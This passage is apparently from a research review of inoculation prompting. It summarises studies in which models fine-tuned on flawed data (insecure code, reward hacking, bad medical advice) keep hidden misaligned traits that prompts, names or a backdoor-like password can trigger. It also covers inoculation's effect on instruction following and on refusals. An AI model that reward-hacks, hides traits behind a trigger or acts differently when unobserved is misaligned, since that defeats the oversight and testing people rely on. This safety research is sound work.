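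### Harmless prompts that revive the trait

Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts could easily bring out the suppressed trait. Even "You write secure code", which describes the opposite of the training data, produced broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code with inoculation. The inoculated models also gave misaligned answers very occasionally under ordinary prompts. Tan and colleagues therefore distinguish inoculation from unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or a tendency from the model entirely.

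*Conditional misalignment* extends this to prompts that don't mention code. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and tested eight such models. The models gave misaligned answers again under the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and did so especially often under a prompt that encouraged political incorrectness. The same prompts did not produce misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code, so ordinary instruction-following can't explain the result.

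A prompt can bring the trait back even if it only superficially resembles the inoculation prompt. In the same study's experiment with data that led models to identify as Hitler, the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the behavior in nine of ten training runs when models were tested without a system prompt. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation and tested without a system prompt. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the nine models but raised the rate to 90% in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates.

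Leakage may be lower when the model writes its own training responses. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers it had produced under the inoculation prompt, harmless variants of the prompt no longer caused misalignment. The exact prompt still caused misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

### Stratified inoculation

Dymkiewicz and colleagues attribute leakage to a gap in the training data, which has no examples of how the model should behave under prompts other than the one used in training. For example, if every training reply is in French and in capitals, and every prompt includes "You write every response in ALL CAPS", a model could fit the data by using capitals only when told to, whenever the prompt discusses writing style, or all the time. The data also has no examples showing that the model should reply in French when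 the prompt lacks the sentence about capitals.

Their remedy is the stratified inoculation described earlier, which supplies the missing examples by pairing clean replies with varied prompts that don't call for the unwanted trait. A classifier first sorts the training data, and only examples it classifies with high confidence as free of the unwanted trait count as clean. The rest, including uncertain ones, keep the inoculation prompt, though the developer can discard any that show the unwanted trait without the wanted one.

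The varied prompts fall into four groups. For French and capitals, they include an ordinary request to be supportive, a fact about snow leopards, an instruction to use only lowercase letters, and an instruction to reject the order to write in capitals. The last two matter because they are about capitalization, like the inoculation prompt, but are paired with uncapitalized replies, so the model learns that a mention of capitals is not enough reason to write in them.

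An account of the method published before the full paper covers five pairs of traits, one fewer than the results given earlier.

| Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself | Sycophancy | Mistral Small 3.2, 24B |
| French | Capital letters | Qwen2.5, 7B |
| Stating how confident it is | Poetic style | Llama 3.1, 8B |
| Historical context | Dangerous advice on extreme sports | Qwen2.5, 7B |
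| Technical terms | Risky financial advice | OLMo 2, 32B |

Repeating the 250 clean examples until they filled 1,250 of the 5,000 training positions raised their share from 5% to 25%. Flawed examples filled the other 3,750.

To measure leakage, Dymkiewicz and colleagues averaged the unwanted trait over tests with no system prompt and with five kinds of prompts that do not request the trait: irrelevant prompts, negations of the inoculation prompt, and prompts that shared its structure, keywords or subject. They left out the inoculation prompt and two paraphrases of it, since a model that shows the trait under those is following the prompt.

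Ordinary inoculation leaked substantially. Stratified inoculation reduced average leakage to the level of models trained only on clean data and preserved more of the wanted trait. In the two settings with harmful advice, it also reduced broad misalignment more than ordinary inoculation did. Misalignment fell almost to its level before fine-tuning with the extreme sports data, but the improvement was smaller with the financial data.

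Further experiments separated the effects of the changes. Giving all the clean examples one neutral prompt recovered much of the wanted trait but reduced leakage only modestly. Using all four groups of prompts reduced leakage further, including under kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Repeating the clean examples also reduced leakage, even when only 1% of the data was clean. But repetition did not reliably strengthen the wanted trait; that took more distinct examples.

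### Sorting errors and deliberate requests

Flawed replies mistakenly placed in the clean group bring the unwanted trait back, because they are paired with ordinary prompts, which is close to plain fine-tuning on flawed replies. Clean replies that end up in the inoculated group do little harm.

The number of misplaced examples doesn't explain the difference. Each error rate is a share of the group that received the misplaced examples, so a 10% rate means about 375 clean replies in the inoculated group but only about 125 flawed replies in the clean group. The flawed replies did more damage even though there were fewer of them. A developer should therefore inoculate any doubtful example, even if this leaves few in the clean group. However, these errors were artificial, and a real classifier might repeatedly miss one particular form of the trait, which could have a different effect.

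After stratified inoculation, the exact inoculation prompt still reliably triggers the suppressed trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested two additions to the method for traits that users should not be able to request.

In dilution, some clean replies also get the inoculation prompt, so the model sees the prompt followed sometimes by the unwanted trait and sometimes by a safe reply. On average, this made the trait much less common under the prompt and left leakage about the same, although more dilution did not always help. When the researchers used rephrasings of the prompt for the clean replies, the model became much less responsive to new requests for the trait, but the exact original prompt still elicited it almost as effectively as before.

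The other addition is the password mentioned in connection with backdoors. The flawed examples include the correct password, three quarters of the clean examples include a wrong one, and the rest include none. The inoculation prompt also appears in 30% of the clean examples. In all five settings, the correct password brought out far more of the trait than any wrong password or no password.

The password can be a reserved token, a vocabulary entry that ordinary text never uses. A company that runs the model on its own servers can strip this token from users' messages, but if it releases the weights, anyone can supply the token. In some settings, the password also brought out part of the trait under a neutral prompt, so the trait does not strictly require both the password and the inoculation prompt.

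### Clean data that strengthens the trigger

Stratified inoculation and its password variant both work by contrast, which can have an unwelcome effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt that began "Your only goal is for your solution to pass the grading script successfully." Clean examples used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and contained the original model's answers to other tasks from the same dataset.

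Every training set had 970 examples, and the researchers varied only the share of flawed ones. They then asked the trained models general questions to measure broad misalignment under three system prompts: the inoculation prompt, the assistant prompt, and a new one that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not describe reward hacking.

| Model | Inoculation prompt | Similar prompt | Assistant prompt |
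|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.3% | 5.0% | About the same |
| All examples flawed | 6.7% | Not stated | Close to untrained |
| 27% flawed | 15.7% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| 20% flawed | 15.7% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

Replacing 776 of the 970 flawed examples with clean ones more than doubled misalignment under the inoculation prompt but made no clear difference under the assistant prompt. The size of the increase is somewhat uncertain because the researchers did three runs per setting and reported each run's highest rate. The total number of examples stayed fixed, so extra training can't explain the increase.

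The effect was strongest when the clean tasks resembled the flawed ones. With 20% of the examples flawed, replacing the original clean examples with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7% under the inoculation prompt. Coding instructions gave 8.8%, science and logic questions 7.6%, and math problems 6.0%.

The effect is stronger in an experiment with number lists. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for as many steps on the original 5,000 lists alone did not produce this effect, and removing the names from all the prompts eliminated it.

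### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, which fits a formula to data while penalizing large coefficients. In their simplified account, the formula predicts the trait from two features of an example, the kind of task (coefficient s) and the trigger (coefficient t). Flawed examples have both features and show the trait, so the formula fits them best when s + t = 1. Clean examples have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, so the formula fits them best when s = 0.

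Let n_p be the number of flawed examples and n_c the number of clean ones. If the tasks match exactly, the regression minimizes

n_p(s + t − 1)² + (a + n_c)s² + ct²,

where a and c are penalties that keep the model close to its original state. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a. A name is a small part of an example compared with the task and the format of the response, so the model has to change more to tie the trait to the name.

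With only flawed examples, it is therefore cheaper to attribute the trait to the task. The student then doesn't show it in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent, even if the trigger is present. Clean examples make that attribution costly because they show the same task without the trait. The coefficient on the trigger has to rise instead, to

t = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + qn_c)).

Here q measures how closely the clean tasks match the flawed ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for the exact match above. Taking 5,000 flawed examples and the constants that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives these values of t:

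| Clean examples | Same tasks (q = 1) | Loosely similar tasks (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The formula also explains why, in a dataset of fixed size, the trigger is strongest at an intermediate mix of clean and flawed examples. With too few clean examples, the model still associates the trait with the task, and with too few flawed ones, it has little evidence linking the trait to anything.

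This account leaves other results unexplained. Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 flawed lists with no clean data, although t stays near zero in the formula in that case. The account also fits an inoculation prompt less well than a name. The prompt is a full instruction the model already understands, so its penalty may not be so much larger than the task's. This might be one reason the increase from 6.7% to 15.7% is modest compared with the change in the German experiment.

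### Confining a trait and strengthening it

In Clarke and colleagues' mixture, as in stratified inoculation, flawed examples carry the inoculation prompt and similar clean examples do not. This contrast teaches the model that the prompt distinguishes the flawed examples. That helps keep the trait out of ordinary conversations, but it can also make the prompt a stronger trigger for the trait.

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they emphasize different test prompts. The leakage average excludes the inoculation prompt, so it would not rise if that prompt became a stronger trigger. Clarke and colleagues found the main increase under that prompt.

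"Dilution" refers to opposite changes in the two studies. Clarke and colleagues add clean examples without the inoculation prompt, which strengthens the trigger, while Dymkiewicz and colleagues add clean examples with the prompt, which weakens the trigger. The regression is consistent with both results. A clean example that carries the prompt has both features but not the trait, so it pulls s + t toward zero. If half the examples with the prompt were clean, the best fit for them would be s + t = 0.5.

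Results differ for prompts that merely resemble the inoculation prompt. Stratified inoculation reduced the trait under such prompts, but in Clarke and colleagues' mixtures, misalignment under the similar prompt was about twice the untrained model's rate. The clean examples may explain the difference. Clarke and colleagues gave all of them the same assistant prompt, while Dymkiewicz and colleagues included negations of the inoculation prompt, which showed the model that a similar sentence should not bring out the trait. Training on the reward hacking mixture with these varied prompts would test that explanation.

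A developer who trained a trial model on the flawed examples alone would have measured 6.7% under the inoculation prompt and might have concluded that the prompt was a weak trigger. The developer would have found the higher rate only by testing a model trained on the final mixture.

### Inoculation without a prompt

Riché and colleagues avoid part of this problem by replacing the inoculation prompt with extra weights that stay fixed during fine-tuning and are absent when the model is in use. The training prompts need no special sentence, so the model has less to associate with the trait.

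Riché and colleagues tested prompts that negated an inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Their basic method produced fewer and much weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, but it retained less of the wanted trait on average. One variant, which learns how strongly to apply the extra weights to each input, kept more of the wanted trait but had slightly more unexpected triggers. Another variant, which also adjusts the weights being fine-tuned, kept about as much of the wanted trait as plain fine-tuning, but several unexpected triggers returned.

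## What inoculation costs in general ability

Inoculation can make a model learn less of the skill that the training data should teach, lose abilities it already had, or refuse fewer harmful requests. The first effect varies with the trait, from slightly lower accuracy on greatest common divisor problems to GPT-4.1 mini failing to learn empathy. Stratified inoculation recovers some of what is lost. Measuring the other two effects requires tests outside the training task, which only a few studies have run.

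### Inoculating clean data

Many real datasets consist mostly of good examples, and a developer who can't find the bad ones has to add the inoculation prompt to every example. Wichers and colleagues tested the extreme case by adding inoculation prompts to data without the unwanted trait. They found no significant loss of performance on any of their four tasks compared with training on the same data without the prompt. On the coding task, this held for both Qwen-2-7B base and Mixtral Instruct. Hard-coded answers also stayed rare, at roughly 6% or less judging by the scale of the charts, although the training prompts had asked for them.

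Readers found this result puzzling and discussed it with several of the researchers in *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. In one training example, the prompt contains an instruction to write code that works only on the given test case, followed by a request for a function that returns the first element of each sublist. The response is a correct general function, which satisfies the request but not the instruction. A model trained on many such examples might learn to ignore instructions more generally.

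Task scores would not reveal this, because solving the coding problem only requires following the problem description, which the training data still rewards. The linear model of inoculation also predicts little loss on the task, because a prompt that asks for hard-coding does not elicit correct solutions before training. But the linear model tracks one trait at a time and does not cover a general willingness to obey.

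Wichers and colleagues therefore ran IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. A first run on clean coding data showed no difference between models trained with and without inoculation. One of the researchers reported this in the discussion and warned that it came from a single training run. The third version of their paper, from late October 2025, added tests that also covered the forum replies. Inoculation again made no difference after training on code, but it lowered IFEval scores after training on clean forum replies. The paper shows the drop in a chart but does not state its size in the text.

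The form of the prompts may explain why only the forum data did harm. A coding prompt contains several instructions, including the problem itself and an order to return only code, and the response follows all but one of them. A forum prompt has a single instruction followed by someone's post. If the instruction is to write a mean reply, a civil response does not follow it. The forum runs were probably longer too, judging by the size of the dataset.

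Both IFEval comparisons used Qwen-2-7B base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so much of its ability to do so would have come from the fine-tuning. The inoculated model's lower score may therefore mean that it learned less from the forum data, not that it lost an ability it already had. The same test on a chat model, which has more instruction-following ability to lose, would be more informative for most developers.

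### Data that is partly clean

The founding papers offer conflicting evidence on datasets between the two extremes. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B base on an equal mix of correct and hard-coded solutions, with the inoculation prompt on all of them. With each of the three prompts they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training, and more than with PTST. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers who ran the backdoor experiments predicted that inoculation would be much less effective on data that is even slightly mixed. In those experiments, half the examples contained secure code, and a prompt that only called the model malicious gave little protection.

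The trigger may explain the difference, because it marks exactly which examples are bad. The coding prompts don't indicate which solutions will be hard-coded, so the model can learn how often to cheat but not when to do it.

One participant suggested telling the model to "Obtain reward by any means possible" and adding that this sometimes means doing what the developer intended. Both good and bad examples would fit this prompt, so a model trained with it would never have to disobey. One of the researchers replied that such general instructions had worked less well than specific ones, probably because current models can't infer from them which flaw the training data contains. If so, the prompts that least harm obedience on clean data may also give the least protection on flawed data.

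Labeling the examples avoids this problem, because the developer can then leave the prompt off the clean ones. Labeling flawed examples as clean is the main error to avoid, because Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that it brings the unwanted trait back. Inoculating clean examples by mistake had little effect on the wanted trait. But they did not report a general test of instruction following, where the forum data suggests the damage would appear.

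### Knowledge and science questions

Tan and colleagues tested whether inoculation made GPT-4.1 less knowledgeable. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The inoculated models scored about as well as models fine-tuned without inoculation, or slightly better. Both groups scored somewhat below the original GPT-4.1.

Models trained on secure code, which Tan and colleagues included as a control, also lost general ability. The loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of coding examples, whether or not the code is flawed, and inoculation neither adds to it nor prevents it. All the inoculated models in this test were trained on insecure code, so the result extends to models trained on rude or sycophantic replies only by analogy.

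An experiment on bad medical advice gave a different pattern. In the LessWrong post *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment* (2026), the author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with several system prompts and tested every version without a system prompt. Misalignment in the table is the share of misaligned answers to 41 questions unrelated to medicine.

| Training data | System prompt in training | Misaligned answers | MMLU accuracy |
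|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.7% | 75.2% |
| Correct medical advice | None | 4.0% | 76.0% |
| Bad medical advice | None | 37.4% | 69.4% |
| Bad medical advice | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% | 75.4% |
| Bad medical advice | 2,500 paraphrases of that prompt | 16.7% | 75.6% |
| Bad medical advice | Three irrelevant facts, such as one about mosquitoes in Iceland | 14.3% | 75.8% |

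Plain fine-tuning on the bad advice lowered the MMLU score by about six percentage points, and every training prompt prevented the loss. If the test used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, chance alone could move a score by around half a point, so the other five scores are practically the same. Prompts stating irrelevant facts protected general ability as well as inoculation prompts did, so the protection here does not depend on what the prompt means.

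Fine-tuning on correct advice did no damage, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the six-point loss. The model may have forgotten some of what it knew, or it may have learned to give wrong answers. The second is plausible because MMLU includes several medical subjects and the training data taught the model to answer medical questions badly. Scores for each subject would help distinguish these explanations.

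Without the training prompt, the inoculated model also showed no sign of what it had learned from the training data. A judge rated, from 0 to 1, how closely answers to new medical questions matched the bad advice in the data. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.765 and the inoculated model 0.048, about the same as the untrained model. With the training prompt restored, the inoculated model scored 0.787, so it had fully learned to give the bad advice.

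This is a good outcome when the training data teaches bad medical advice. If the data had also taught something useful, the model could score high on MMLU without having learned any of it for ordinary use. GPT-4.1 behaved differently, since its inoculated versions still wrote insecure code under neutral prompts and still had the small loss on MMLU and GPQA. But the side effects of training don't always carry over to ordinary prompts when the trained behavior does. The model trained with irrelevant facts scored 0.473 for bad advice without any prompt and lost nothing on MMLU.

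The experiment used one model and one dataset and trained only a very small set of added weights. Larger weight changes could do damage that changing the prompt would not undo.

### Refusing harmful requests

Inoculation on flawed data trains a model to follow bad instructions. Tan and colleagues expected this to weaken refusals somewhat, because earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to comply with instructions can make it less safe. Both groups that introduced inoculation prompting tested for this with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

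| Model | Training data | Harmful compliance, compared with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B base | Hard-coded solutions | Slightly lower |
| Mixtral Instruct | Hard-coded solutions | Slightly lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Hard-coded solutions | Higher |
| Qwen-2-7B base | Toxic forum replies | No significant difference |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Slightly higher, but not significantly |

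The coding results are hard to interpret because two of the three models are base models. A base model has had little or no training in refusing requests, so its score depends partly on whether it can follow the request at all. Qwen2.5-7B base also hard-coded more answers when asked to, which suggests inoculation made it more obedient in general. Mixtral Instruct and GPT-4.1 are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a chat model, and their scores moved slightly in opposite directions.

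Tan and colleagues suggest inoculating a model before its safety training, so that safety training can repair any damage to refusals. This is easy for a company that trains its own models from the start. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's finished chat model can't change the order and would have to add safety training afterward.

Inoculation prompts should make a model more obedient when the training data is flawed and less obedient when it is clean. If the prompt asks for malice, malicious responses train the model to comply, while good responses train it to ignore the request. The latter could hurt instruction following but might even strengthen refusals. Wichers and colleagues ran IFEval on models trained on clean data and StrongREJECT on models trained on flawed data. Running both benchmarks on both kinds of model would test this prediction directly.

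### Larger models and longer training

Among the larger studies from 2026, Riché and colleagues come closest to measuring general ability. Their nine setups include models of up to 70 billion parameters, and they scored the coherence of answers as well as the traits. They tested three methods that replace the inoculation prompt with extra weights. All three gave more coherent answers than plain fine-tuning on the flawed data, and two gave answers at least about as coherent as training on clean data did. This resembles the MMLU result for bad medical advice, where suppressing the unwanted trait also prevented other damage. However, coherence is a weak test of general ability, because a model can lose a good deal of knowledge and still write sensible paragraphs.

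Longer training could reduce general ability further. One of the researchers agreed in the LessWrong discussion that inoculation may protect less in longer forum and coding runs because the model learns to ignore the prompt. If the model is learning to ignore instructions in general, its IFEval score should fall at the same time. Measuring protection and IFEval scores at several points in one long run would test whether both decline for the same reason.

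Inoculation prompting has a disadvantage in reinforcement learning that it doesn't have in supervised fine-tuning, where the responses are fixed and the prompt can't change what the model practices. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so an inoculation prompt can steer it toward the unwanted strategies, which Riché and colleagues list as a known drawback. A model told to cheat may spend more of its training cheating and less of it solving problems.

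### Where to put the instruction

Wichers and colleagues put the inoculation prompt in the user message because, in preliminary experiments, this reduced capabilities less than putting it in the system message. They give no figures and do not say which tasks they tried.

One possible reason is how much of the training prompt remains at test time. When the developer removes an instruction from the user message, the task and the rest of that message remain. An inoculation prompt in the system message may be the entire message, so removing it changes how every conversation opens. The model may then treat the new opening as a different situation and show less of what it learned. Riché and Warncke's experiment with two styles fits this explanation, since both styles disappeared when the test prompts lacked the kind of opening line used in training.

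The MMLU results are consistent with this, even though both experiments put the inoculation prompt in the system message, because MMLU measures knowledge the model had before fine-tuning. That knowledge does not have to carry over from the training prompts.

The position of the inoculation prompt may also affect which instructions a model learns to ignore. Wichers and colleagues put their inoculation prompts in the user message, which is also where IFEval puts its instructions, so IFEval was a suitable test for their models. If the inoculation prompt is in the system message and the data is clean, the model may instead learn to ignore system messages, which companies use to set rules for their chatbots. A developer who inoculates that way should test whether the model still follows an ordinary system message, such as one telling it to discuss only the company's products.
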